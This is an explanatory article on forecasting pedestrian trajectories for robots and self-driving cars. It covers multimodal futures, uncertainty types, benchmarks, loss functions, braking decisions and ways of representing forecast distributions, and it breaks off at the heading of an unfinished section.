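# Predicting where people will walk: why robots and self-driving cars must model several plausible futures

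## One observed path, several possible continuations

Human trajectory prediction means forecasting where people will be over the next few seconds from where they have been over the last few. Most of the research deals with pedestrians and treats each one as a point moving across flat ground. Machines that move among people, chiefly service robots and self-driving cars, use these forecasts and have little time to compute them. Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues (2019) note in their survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* that a car works under hard real-time limits and a robot has only the computer it carries. Neither can simply wait until it is certain, because people nearby will also react if it brakes or stands still.

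In the usual arrangement, described in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025), a robot or self-driving car works out its own position, detects the people around it, forecasts their movement, plans its own, and then steers. Most published tests isolate the forecasting step and give it noise-free positions, which real sensors do not provide.

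### The task

Take a scene with $N$ people in it. For person $i$ the input is a series of observed positions, $X_i^1,\dots,X_i^{T_{obs}}$, each a pair of ground coordinates, at equal intervals of time. The intervals matter. A path is only a line on the ground, while a trajectory also fixes when the person is at each point of it, and a car needs the timing as much as the line. The forecaster may also receive scene information $S$, such as a map or a camera image. Its job is to fill in the positions $Y_i^t$ for the next $T_{pred}$ steps. In its most general form the answer is a probability distribution over everybody's future:

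$$p(Y_1,\dots,Y_N \mid X_1,\dots,X_N,\,S)$$

A point forecast gives only a single trajectory for each person. *Multimodal Trajectory Prediction* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) defines the wider task as returning $K$ trajectories per person, with the point forecast as the special case $K=1$.

A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it reaches. Rudenko and colleagues call 1 to 2 seconds short-term and anything up to 20 seconds long-term. The standard tests use 4.8 seconds. In most of the datasets that Amirian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared in *OpenTraj*, pedestrians average 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second. At that speed, a person covers roughly 5 to 7 metres in 4.8 seconds, about the width of a two-lane street.

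### What the past leaves open

Huang and colleagues describe someone walking along a pavement beside a building. The person's last few seconds of walking fit equally well with entering the building, crossing the road or carrying on along the side path. Each of these kinds of future is a mode. Small variations within a kind, such as walking 20 centimetres further to the left, do not make a new mode. A distribution with several modes is multimodal. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "multimodal" usually means mixing kinds of data, such as images and text.)

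Some physically possible paths are unlikely because people give way to one another and keep out of each other's personal space. A forecast is socially plausible when it respects such norms, though Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Social GAN* that formalizing them is not trivial.

A person's past path doesn't determine where she will walk next, partly because she knows where she is going and a few seconds of positions may not reveal it to the forecaster. Nobody can be sure yet of other things, such as how an approaching cyclist will respond to her. She also has some decisions still to make. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of stopping to check a phone, turning aside to greet a friend and hesitating halfway across.

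In *From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2021), Mangalam, An and colleagues sort these into two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the walker's goal is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge. Uncertainty from other people's reactions and the randomness of human decisions is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance and no further knowledge would remove it. In their example, a person at a crossing fully intends to cross once the light turns green, but she might still swerve around other pedestrians, speed up before the light changes or stop suddenly for a cyclist.

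Their forecaster has the same two stages. It estimates a probability map of destinations, draws $K_e$ destinations from it, and then draws $K_a$ routes to each. For the 4.8-second horizon they set $K_a=1$, reasoning that short routes to the same point hardly differ. At 30 seconds, with 20 destinations, going from one route each to five cut the average error on drone footage from 47.9 to 39.5 pixels. Some of that gain is automatic, because the score counts only the closest guess and 100 guesses will usually include a closer one than 20.

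It is debatable whether uncertainty about a pedestrian's goal is really epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the distinction with someone who speaks no Swahili and may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as about how a coin will land. A dictionary would resolve the first doubt but not the second. They then acknowledge that the distinction depends on what one holds fixed, since two classes that overlap when a learner has one measurement can separate completely once it has a second. Similarly, if a system's only input is past positions, a million more recordings will not reveal where this particular pedestrian is heading. If it also measures which way her head is turned, some of the uncertainty may disappear.

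A common calculation in machine learning in fact puts the goal on the other side. *Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) applies it to trajectory forecasts from an ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same job:

$$\underbrace{I(y;\,W\mid x,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}=\underbrace{H(y\mid x,D)}_{\text{total}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{W}\,[H(y\mid x,W)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the future, $D$ the training data, $W$ the weights of a model and $H$ the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Suppose two models predict whether a person at the kerb will cross or stay. If both give a 50% chance of crossing, each has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does their averaged prediction. The difference is zero, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one model gives 100% and the other 0%, the averaged prediction is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model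 has zero entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty here measures disagreement between models. A well-trained ensemble whose members all give 50% because none has access to the person's goal would therefore have only aleatoric uncertainty, whereas Mangalam and colleagues label uncertainty about the goal epistemic.

Their scheme is also awkward because it classifies other people's intentions as aleatoric, even though those people know their own intentions just as the walker knows hers. The same fact therefore changes category depending on whose future is being forecast. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the boundary as a modelling decision rather than a property of the world, which seems right. For an engineer, it is useful to know whether more training data, a better sensor, or only the passage of time would reduce a given uncertainty.

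When a scene contains several people, a forecast can be marginal or joint. A marginal forecast covers one person at a time, though it may use the neighbours' past movement, while a joint forecast covers everyone together. Suppose two people are walking towards each other down a corridor, and each is equally likely to step to their own right or left. Marginal forecasts of 50% for each side are correct for each person. But combining them as if they were independent puts half the probability on cases where one steps right, the other steps left, and they collide. A joint forecast can split nearly all the probability equally between both stepping right and both stepping left, leaving almost none for collisions. Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, consider joint reasoning critical for driving, but most early work was marginal,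 perhaps because the joint problem has so many more dimensions.

### Sequence models

Older forecasting programs predicted walking from hand-written rules, such as the attractions and repulsions of the social force model. Most current ones learn from recordings using a sequence model, which is a neural network that takes an ordered series as input and can produce another as output. The recurrent network, the simplest kind to picture, keeps a short list of numbers called the hidden state. At each time step, it uses the same weights to compute a new state from the old one and the latest position. Over long series, the influence of early steps on training tends to fade. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the state to keep or overwrite, which reduces this fading but doesn't eliminate it.

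Forecasters commonly use two such networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the observed positions and summarises them in its final state. The decoder starts from that summary and predicts the future positions. It often predicts one position at a time and uses each prediction as the next input, so early mistakes can build up. The states can be small; Gupta and colleagues used 16 numbers in the encoder and 32 in the decoder.

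A transformer uses an operation called attention instead of a running state. Attention compares every time step with every other and learns how much weight to give each comparison, and it can also include other people in the scene. The transformer handles long series better and processes the time steps in parallel. However, Finet and colleagues point out that its computation grows with the square of the input's length and that it needs a lot of training data, and pedestrian data is scarce.

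### Measuring the error

Two measures dominate the field. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between forecast and recorded position over all future steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone. For one person, with $\hat Y^t$ the forecast, $Y^t$ the recorded position and $T$ future steps numbered from 1:

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat Y^t-Y^t\rVert \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat Y^{T}-Y^{T}\rVert$$

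Suppose a person has been walking in a straight line at 1.25 metres per second, or half a metre every 0.4 seconds. The forecaster predicts that she will continue straight, but she turns left after the first 0.4 seconds and keeps walking at the same speed.

| Step | Forecast | Recorded | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (1.0, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.45 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0) | (1.1, 0.8) | 0.89 |

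The ADE is (0 + 0.45 + 0.89) / 3 = 0.45 metres and the FDE is 0.89 metres. If she had walked straight on, both would have been zero. The forecast and the observed path are the same in both cases, so one person's score depends on which future happened as well as on the quality of the forecast. When a forecaster returns several trajectories, papers usually report the error of the closest one.

### The recordings

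Researchers usually test prediction models on two collections, ETH and UCY, named after ETH Zurich and the University of Cyprus. Cameras filmed pedestrians from above at a university entrance, on a campus and on two city streets, and annotators marked their positions by hand. Gupta and colleagues count 1,536 pedestrians across five datasets: ETH, HOTEL, UNIV, ZARA1 and ZARA2. The five datasets cover four places, because ZARA1 and ZARA2 show the same street, though papers often describe them as five scenes.

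The protocol has changed little since. Positions are 0.4 seconds apart. The forecaster receives 8 of them (3.2 seconds) and predicts the next 12 (4.8 seconds); some papers also report an 8-step forecast. Researchers train on four of the sets and test on the fifth, then repeat until each set has been the test set. This is meant to show how well a forecaster works in an unfamiliar place, but when ZARA1 is the test set, the training data includes ZARA2, which shows the same place.

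The ETH/UCY recordings total less than an hour of video, going by the durations that Amirian and colleagues list. They also found that people in these recordings walk unusually straight, which makes simple methods look better than they are. On HOTEL, in tests by Gupta and colleagues, a fitted straight line had an ADE of 0.39 metres over 4.8 seconds, against 0.86 for a plain LSTM. Averaged over all five sets, the LSTM did slightly better, at 0.70 metres against 0.79. Finet and colleagues describe ETH/UCY as small by modern standards but still the de facto benchmark.

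The Stanford Drone Dataset is larger and more varied. Its 60 videos, filmed from above at eight places on the Stanford campus, show cyclists, skateboarders, golf carts, cars and buses as well as pedestrians. According to the table published with the dataset (Stanford, 2016), pedestrians make up 87.5% of the road users in the scene called "quad" but only 33% in "deathCircle", where cyclists are the majority. Mangalam and colleagues report more than 11,000 pedestrians in total. The short test again uses 3.2 seconds of observation and 4.8 seconds of forecast, but papers generally give the errors in pixels, so they can't be compared directly with the ETH/UCY errors, which are in metres.

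All these collections record only the path each person took, not the others that could have followed from the same few seconds, and more filming would not change that. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) shows a man walking towards some parked cars. A forecast that sends him to one of the cars is reasonable, but the test counts it as an error because he went elsewhere.

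To address this, the researchers rebuilt seven of the filmed scenes in a driving simulator. Annotators watched the first 5 seconds of a scene, then took control of one walker and steered it to a given destination within 10.4 seconds, without bumping into anyone. This produced 750 trajectories for 127 walkers, an average of 5.9 continuations of each observed path. The researchers chose the destinations, about three per walker, so the share of annotators who took each route can't be used to estimate how often real people would take it.

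## Why a single forecast fails

A woman is walking along a pavement at 1.4 metres per second and has just reached a spot where people often cross. In 3 seconds she will be either 4.2 metres further along the pavement or 4.2 metres out into the road. Of the people whose last few seconds looked like hers, 70% stayed on the pavement and 30% crossed. If we write each position as metres along the pavement and metres into the road from where she is now, the two futures are $A=(4.2,\,0)$ and $B=(0,\,4.2)$, which are 5.9 metres apart.

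A point forecast gives a single position, which depends on the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. A model trained on squared error predicts a position between the two futures, while one trained on unsquared distance predicts only the more likely future.

### The average of two futures

For a forecast $f$, the expected squared error is

$$0.7\,\lVert f-A\rVert^2+0.3\,\lVert f-B\rVert^2$$

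Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.7(f-A)+0.3(f-B)=0$, so $f=0.7A+0.3B=(2.94,\,1.26)$. This mean of the two futures puts her 1.26 metres into the road, where she will not be in either case. It also has her walking only 3.2 metres in 3 seconds, which is slower than her actual pace. Yet its expected squared error is 7.4 m², against 10.6 m² for the forecast that she stays on the pavement, so training will favour it.

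The same holds for any number of futures with any probabilities. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, gave the standard proof for neural networks. Write $\mu(x)$ for the mean of all the futures $Y$ that can follow an input $x$. The expected squared error then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)-Y\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)-\mu(x)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-\mu(x)\rVert^2$$

The cross term disappears because deviations from a mean average out to zero. The first term on the right is zero only when $f(x)=\mu(x)$, and the second does not depend on the forecast. Bishop derives this for unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit any function, so a bigger dataset or network only brings the forecast closer to the mean. In the kerb example, the second term is the 7.4 m², and no forecaster with the same input can get below it. *Semantic Flow Regularization* (2026), a paper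 about language models, uses the same step to show that the mean of two well-separated modes falls in the thinly populated region between them, whatever their weights.

### The likelier future alone

Suppose the loss is plain distance instead. The expected error can be rearranged as

$$0.7\lVert f-A\rVert+0.3\lVert f-B\rVert=0.4\lVert f-A\rVert+0.3\big(\lVert f-A\rVert+\lVert f-B\rVert\big)$$

The bracket is the length of a route from $A$ to $B$ through $f$, so it can't be less than the straight-line distance of 5.9 metres. The remaining term is smallest when $f=A$. The best forecast is therefore the likelier future, with an expected error of 1.8 metres, and it omits the possibility of a crossing.

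| Forecast for 3 s ahead | Expected squared error | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, (2.94, 1.26) | 7.4 m² | 2.5 m |
| Pavement, (4.2, 0) | 10.6 m² | 1.8 m |
| Road, (0, 4.2) | 24.7 m² | 4.2 m |

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out the general rule that the best forecast of a single number is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error. On a plane, the counterpart of the median is the geometric median, the point with the smallest expected distance to the possible outcomes. If one exact position has more than half the probability, the geometric median is that position. Real futures scatter around such positions, which pulls the geometric median slightly towards the less likely future. With a scatter of 0.5 metres (one standard deviation in each direction) around both kerb futures, it moves about 0.4 metres from the pavement future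 towards the crossing.

Minimising plain distance does not always drop options, however. If the woman could also turn back the way she came, and all three options were equally likely, the geometric median would be 2.4 metres straight out into the road. She would pass through that point if she crossed, but not at 3 seconds, so minimising plain distance would still have produced an average.

Two equally likely futures are a special case for absolute error. Every forecast between the two outcomes, including the outcomes themselves, is optimal, because moving towards one reduces the error on it by exactly as much as it increases the error on the other. The forecast that training returns is therefore close to arbitrary. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) considers a fair coin toss and concludes that absolute error, like squared error, yields a forecast between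 the two outcomes that matches neither, but under absolute error the midpoint is only one of many optimal forecasts.

Forecasters probably average some futures because those futures are almost equally likely. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018) shows a vehicle approaching a junction where a right turn is only slightly likelier than going straight on. The paper's single-output network predicted roughly the mean of the two paths, although the losses in the paper measure plain distance. Gupta and colleagues likewise attribute the "average behavior" of earlier pedestrian forecasters to a loss that minimises Euclidean distance. That explanation is right for squared distance. With plain distance, when one future is clearly likelier, the forecaster should predict that future instead of averaging it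 with the rarer one.

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of loss. ADE and FDE are both plain distances, so a test that ranks single forecasts by FDE will rank a forecaster that always keeps this woman on the pavement (1.8 metres) above one that reports the mean (2.5). Neither forecast shows that she might reach the far side of the road. Gneiting gives an odd example of such a ranking, using a simulated asset price. A forecaster who answered 0.05 every day had an average absolute error of 0.96, slightly lower than the 0.97 of a forecaster who knew the process and reported the true mean.

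Both kerb forecasts come from a forecaster that knows the 70/30 split exactly. Each minimises its expected loss, so greater accuracy from the same input would not remove them. A new input could shift the odds, but even at 90/10 the mean would lie 0.42 metres into the road, and the distance forecast would not change.

### One broad peak

Adding a measure of spread to the mean is not enough to represent the two kerb futures. Bishop points out that least-squares training already supplies such a measure, since the error left over after training estimates the variance. Together, the mean and variance define a Gaussian, or bell curve. But least squares can't distinguish a Gaussian from any other distribution with the same mean and variance, including one made up of the two kerb futures.

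With the same 0.5-metre scatter, the matching Gaussian is a long ellipse stretched between pavement and road, with a standard deviation of 2.8 metres along its length and 0.5 metres across it. Its probability density is highest at the mean, but she is actually over 500 times likelier to be within a few centimetres of the pavement future than within the same distance of the mean. The Gaussian also gives a 20% chance that she will be between 1 and 2 metres from the kerb after 3 seconds, when the true chance is under 2%.

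Samples from such a distribution have the same problem. *Where Will They Go?* (Xie, Pugeault and colleagues, 2026) describes "mixed-mode" trajectories, which run between distinct patterns of movement and are implausible in real scenes. The paper's forecaster models crossing and not crossing separately, much as a mixture distribution gives each future its own peak and weight.

A forecast with a single peak is enough when the possible futures are very close together. In *MDN-VJEPA*, Huang (2026) trained a single-Gaussian model and a mixture model on simulated data with two branches, each with a scatter of 0.12 units. When the branches were 0.1 or 0.2 units apart, the single Gaussian was as accurate as the mixture or marginally better. At 0.5 units, its mismatch with the true distribution was about six times the mixture's, and at 2.5 units it was about 87 times.

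### When to brake

Suppose a car will pass the spot opposite the woman in 3 seconds. The car is 1.8 metres wide and drives outside a row of parked cars, with its centre line 4.2 metres from the kerb. If she crosses and the car keeps going, it hits her. Assume that braking reliably prevents the collision, and that the penalty is 1 unit for braking, due to delay and discomfort, and 1,000 units for a collision.

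With a crossing probability of $p$, driving on has an expected cost of $1000p$ and braking costs 1 whatever she does. So the car should brake whenever

$$p>\frac{1}{1000}=0.1\%$$

At a probability of 30%, the choice is between expected losses of 300 and 1. The general principle is to choose what Gneiting calls the "Bayes act", the action $a$ with the smallest expected loss $\mathbb{E}[L(a,Y)]$ over all possible outcomes.

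Both point forecasts lead to the wrong action here. The distance forecast puts her on the pavement. The mean puts her 1.26 metres into the road, 2 metres clear of the car's side, so a planner that treats the mean as her actual position will compute a collision penalty of zero, even though the average penalty across her possible positions is 300.

The planner also cannot recover $p$ from these forecasts. The distance forecast is the same pavement position whether the chance of crossing is 0.05% or 49%, although the planner should brake only in the second case. If the planner already knew both futures, it could in principle recover the probability from the mean by dividing 1.26 by 4.2 to get 30%. But at the braking threshold the mean is 4 millimetres from the kerb line, and no forecaster is that precise.

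Some planners need an explicit collision probability. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (Trevisan, Mustafa et al., 2025) describes a robot that effectively rejects candidate paths whose collision probability exceeds a chosen limit. If the forecast gives only one exact position for each person at each moment, every probability is 0 or 1, and the choice of limit makes no difference.

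Huang's second experiment tests what happens when a robot plans using only the mean predicted trajectory. A simulated robot had to choose an action near an obstacle, after which chance would send it along one of two branches. The uncertainty was about the robot's own movement rather than a pedestrian's, but the arithmetic is the same. Huang gave one planner only the mean trajectory from a trained model and gave another the full distribution from the same model. The planner with only the mean collided in 55.6% of runs, compared with 0.25% for the planner with the full distribution. A planner with a single Gaussian had essentially no collisions, but its path was about 25% longer because it steered around a region between the branches where the robot would rarely be.

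The 0.1% threshold depends on the assumptions. If braking averts only half of the collisions, the threshold doubles to 0.2%. If only one crossing in ten would end in a collision, it rises to 1%. Taken literally, the rule would also make cars brake for a great many people walking near a kerb, so milder actions such as easing off are worth considering. The values assigned to the harms of braking and collision are invented, but any realistic ratio between them puts the threshold far below the 50% at which a distance forecast would switch from predicting no crossing to predicting one.

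### When re-planning is enough

Many robots nevertheless plan with a single forecast for each person. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) cites several recent planners that assume people keep their current velocity. This can be reasonable because such a robot typically plans a few seconds ahead, carries out only the first step, and plans again with fresh observations. An error about where somebody will be in 3 seconds does little harm if the robot discards that part of the plan a tenth of a second later.

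Forecasts are also much more accurate over short periods. In tests on vehicles by Cui and colleagues, a single forecast was off by 0.34 metres at 1 second and 4.14 metres at 6 seconds. For pedestrians, assuming constant velocity works well over short periods, according to TUM MIRMI's *Motion Prediction*, an interview with researchers in Munich, although their data covered only people on pavements. After 0.3 seconds, the two futures at the kerb are 0.6 metres apart, about the width of a person.

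A safety margin can absorb a small forecast error. If a pedestrian crosses the road when the forecast had them staying on the pavement, a keep-out circle with a 1-metre radius around the forecast position still covers them for the first half second. By 3 seconds, the circle would need a radius of 5.9 metres and would block most streets.

Richer forecasts also have a drawback. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) compared planning with and without forecast uncertainty. Including the uncertainty gave a slightly more cautious path that took longer, though the paper still favours including it.

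The strongest recent result for simple forecasts doesn't show that re-planning can cope with a wrong forecast. Mundane (2026), in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation*, tested a robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second that forecast a single path for each person 4 seconds ahead and re-planned every 0.1 seconds. It had no collisions in 300 simulated runs, while a version that treated people as standing still collided in 82% of the dense-crowd runs. The experiment therefore shows that anticipating movement is far better than ignoring it. But the simulated walkers moved in straight lines or circles, and the predictor used exactly those rules, so nobody did anything unexpected. The forecasting robot also ran out of time before reaching its goal in 59% of the dense-crowd runs.

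A short calculation gives a better idea of when it does. Suppose the forecaster has the woman staying on the pavement, and she turns into the road. The vehicle travels at speed $v$. It needs a time $t_s$ to recognise the turn and a time $t_r$ before the brakes take hold, and then it slows at a rate $a$. From her turn until it stops, it covers

$$v\,t_s+v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Dividing by $v$ gives how many seconds away the vehicle has to be when she turns. She is walking towards its path at speed $u$ during that time. In the worst case the vehicle would arrive just as she enters its path, so it can always stop if the gap between her and the near edge of that path is at least

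$$g=u\left(t_s+t_r+\frac{v}{2a}\right)$$

The table assumes that the robot and the car each take 0.4 seconds to recognise the turn. The robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², while the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². These are plausible round numbers for a small robot and a car on a dry road.

| | Robot, 2 m/s | Car, 30 km/h | Car, 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelled before recognising the turn | 0.8 m | 3.3 m | 5.6 m |
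| Travelled before the brakes take hold | 0.4 m | 4.2 m | 6.9 m |
| Travelled while braking | 1.0 m | 5.0 m | 13.8 m |
| Total | 2.2 m | 12.5 m | 26.3 m |
| Gap needed, $g$ | 1.5 m | 2.1 m | 2.6 m |

In the kerb example, the near side of the car's path is 3.3 metres from the woman. Even at 50 km/h, the car is 42 metres away when she turns and needs 26 metres to stop. So re-planning makes up for the bad forecast, and the car doesn't need to brake 3 seconds ahead on a 30% chance. It can keep going, watch what she does, and decide at the last moment when braking still works. The 0.1% rule applies to that decision, and by then the observations may have shown what she will do.

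If there are no parked cars and the car drives 1 metre from the kerb, the pedestrian enters its path 0.7 seconds after turning. Recognition and reaction take 0.9 seconds, so the car can reach her before it starts to brake. Driving more slowly would make the impact less severe, but it reduces only the last term in the formula, not the delay. The robot has the same difficulty in a narrow corridor, with much milder consequences. The car needs a wider gap under other assumptions. At 50 km/h, the gap must be 3.7 metres on a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², and 5.7 metres on a dry road for a child running at 3 metres per second. Re-planning also relies on each new forecast recognising what has changed, which did not happen in time before the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

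With a 1-metre gap, the car at 50 km/h has to start reacting about 0.8 seconds before the pedestrian turns on a dry road, and 1.5 seconds before on the wet road. A forecast that keeps her on the pavement until she leaves it cannot provide that warning, however often the car re-plans. A common test of crossing prediction requires about this much warning. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) follows that test, using a sequence of camera images, the pedestrian's position in them and the vehicle's speed to predict whether she will cross between 1 and 2 seconds later.

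## Choosing how to represent the spread

Forecasters can express a possible crossing and its probability in several forms, and the form limits what a planner can calculate from it.

| Form | Output for one person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian at each step | One ellipse per moment | Fills the gap between options |
| Mixture, or weighted modes | A few paths with probabilities | A short list can omit rare options |
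| Goals, then routes | A map of end points, and routes to them | Needs an image or map of the place |
| Occupancy grid | A probability for every cell at every moment | Does not link one moment to the next |
| Samples | Complete paths without probabilities | Can miss rare futures by chance |
| Motion tokens | Paths built from small standard moves | Slow generation, many runs |
| Reachable set | Everywhere the person could get to | No probabilities, and soon very large |

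### A Gaussian at each step

*Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) treats pedestrian forecasting as sequence generation. It gives each pedestrian an LSTM, pools the hidden states of neighbours, and predicts a two-dimensional Gaussian for each future position. Five numbers define each Gaussian: two coordinates for the centre, a spread in each direction and a correlation. A 12-step forecast therefore takes only 60 numbers per person, and a planner can use them to calculate the chance that someone is in a given area at a given moment. But a single Gaussian has only one peak, so it can't represent crossing the road and staying on the kerb as separate outcomes.

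### A mixture over whole paths

Suppose a mixture has $K$ modes, and mode $k$ has probability $\pi_k$. At step $t$ it has a centre $\mu_k^t$ and a covariance $\Sigma_k^t$, which sets the size and direction of the ellipse. The likelihood of a complete path $Y$, given the observations $X$, is

$$p(Y\mid X)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal N\!\left(Y^t;\ \mu_k^t,\ \Sigma_k^t\right)$$

For the woman at the kerb, $K=2$. With probability 0.7 she stays on the pavement, and her expected position after $t$ seconds is $(1.4t,\,0)$. With probability 0.3 she crosses, and it is $(0,\,1.4t)$. Let the scatter grow steadily, with a standard deviation of $t/6$ metres in each direction, so that it reaches 0.5 metres at 3 seconds. The car will drive over the strip of its lane between 3.3 and 5.1 metres from the kerb. Her chance of being in that strip at time $t$ is

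$$0.3\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{5.1-1.4t}{t/6}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{3.3-1.4t}{t/6}\right)\right]+0.7\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{5.1}{t/6}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{3.3}{t/6}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 3 seconds the first bracket is 0.928 and the second is practically zero, so the answer is 0.3 × 0.928, or 28%. The last column of the table gives the answer from a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

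| Seconds ahead | In the car's path, mixture | In the car's path, single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 21% | 8% |
| 3.0 | 28% | 13% |
| 3.5 | 19% | 16% |
| 4.0 | 7% | 17% |

The single Gaussian gives less than half the correct probability at 3 seconds and more than twice the correct probability at 4 seconds, when a woman who crossed would usually be past the car.

In the likelihood formula, the sum over modes is outside the product over time, so each path belongs to one mode from start to finish. Some forecasters use a separate mixture at every step. *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking* (Shi, 2026) does this with an LSTM that outputs new weights and Gaussians for each position. If a program drew each of 12 steps independently from a 70/30 mixture, only 1.4% of the paths would stay in one mode, and the rest would jump between pavement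 and road. The program can avoid this by feeding each drawn position back into the LSTM, so a path that has started to cross tends to continue.

Mixtures over whole paths have a milder form of the same problem. Within each mode, the formula treats the errors at different steps as independent, but someone who walks faster than expected will be ahead of the forecast at every step. If each position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the distance between consecutive positions has an error of about 0.7 metres, while a pedestrian covers only 0.56 metres in a 0.4-second step. A path sampled this way would often go backwards, though the probabilities for each single moment can still be right.

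### Anchors with probabilities

Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019) built *MultiPath*, a mixture of this kind, for self-driving cars at Waymo. They first grouped recorded trajectories by shape and averaged each group to get an anchor, a standard path such as a gentle left turn. A network then takes a top-down view of the scene and outputs a probability for each anchor, a correction that fits the anchor to the actual road, and an ellipse for each time step. They fixed the anchors in advance because mixtures that learn everything at once tend to suffer from mode collapse.

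With 16 anchors and 30 time steps, the forecast for one road user takes 2,416 numbers, and the network produces them in one pass. A planner can use the predicted paths directly, yielding to one and ignoring another, or calculate the chance of a collision from the ellipses.

In tests on Waymo's driving data, the likeliest path had an ADE of 1.17 metres over 6 seconds, the same as a network that predicted only one path. The closest of the five likeliest paths had an ADE of 0.58 metres. Some of that improvement comes automatically from scoring only the closest of several guesses, so a comparison with another multi-path method is more useful. The paper compared its method with a generator that turns random numbers into trajectories. The generator had an ADE of 0.77 metres with five samples and 0.63 with fifteen, even after excluding the one training run in five that failed.

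The results on the Stanford Drone Dataset were weaker. Chai and colleagues used 65 anchors, consisting of straight lines in 16 directions at four lengths, plus one for standing still. The most likely path had an ADE of 28.3 pixels, slightly worse than the 26.1 of a straight line fitted to the past positions. The closest of five predicted paths had an ADE of 17.5, so the anchors helped by supplying alternatives.

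Fixed anchors are also wasteful. *MultiPath++* (2021) points out that most anchors don't suit a given scene, so the forecaster needs many and discards nearly all of them. The paper replaces them with learned vectors that the network turns into paths suited to the scene. Current forecasters often use this form. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), for example, outputs $K$ trajectories per road user, each with a confidence score.

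Using a short list of trajectories is a problem for safety. In Waymo's public benchmark, forecasters submit six trajectories per road user. A path with a 1% chance of crossing can be left off the list in favour of a sixth variation on walking straight ahead, even though 1% is ten times the braking threshold in the kerb example. The planner can't detect that anything is missing unless the forecaster also passes on the leftover probability.

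### Goals first, then routes

The forecaster by Mangalam and colleagues, which chooses destinations and then routes, uses images for both its inputs and its predictions. It labels each pixel of an overhead picture by type of surface and adds the observed positions as extra image layers. From these it produces a heatmap, an image in which each pixel holds the probability that the person will be there at the end of the horizon. It makes similar maps for a few waypoints. It then samples a goal and waypoints from these maps and produces a map for each remaining time step.

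A planner can read each destination's probability from the first map and rule out impossible places by setting their pixels to zero. However, the method needs an image of the scene and much more computation than one that uses a list of coordinates.

Predicting the goal first mainly improves the forecast of the goal. On the Stanford recordings, the closest of 20 paths had an FDE of 11.9 pixels, against 15.6 for the best earlier method, a 24% reduction. The paper's figure of 31.7% apparently comes from dividing the difference by the new error instead of the old one. The ADE fell by only 11%, and on ETH/UCY it equalled the best earlier result, at 0.18 metres.

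The word "goal" can be misleading over short horizons, because after 4.8 seconds someone may be only halfway across a road. A person who steps into the road and turns back ends on the pavement, so the goal map groups her with people who never left the pavement, and only the waypoints and routes show the difference.

Some ways of turning a map into a single position can also reintroduce averaging. Mangalam and colleagues use softargmax, which takes a weighted average of all pixel positions. It works well on a map with one sharp peak, but if the map has two peaks, it can return a point between them.

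### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid divides the ground into cells and gives each cell a probability for each future moment. It can represent any shape of distribution, including that of a crowd splitting around an obstacle. To find the chance that a person will be in the car's path 3 seconds from now, the planner adds up that person's probability over the cells in the path.

Grids take a lot of memory. One that covers 80 by 80 metres in 20-centimetre cells at 30 time steps holds 4.8 million numbers, about 2,000 times as many as the 16-anchor mixture for one road user. A single grid can cover everybody in the scene, which reduces the difference, but then the planner can't distinguish one road user from another.

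Even a grid for one person doesn't show how the probabilities at different moments are related. Suppose a planner has a grid with the probabilities in the mixture column of the table above (2%, 21%, 28%, 19% and 7%) and needs the chance that the woman is in the car's path at one or more of those five moments. If the same futures account for all five figures, the chance is 28%. If different futures account for each, it is about 76%. The grid is consistent with both. With the mixture, the planner can tell that the chance is at most 30%, because only the crossing mode ever enters the path and its total probability is 30%.

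Chai and colleagues note that a mixture is easy to convert into a grid, but they see no obvious way to recover trajectories from one.

### Samples without weights

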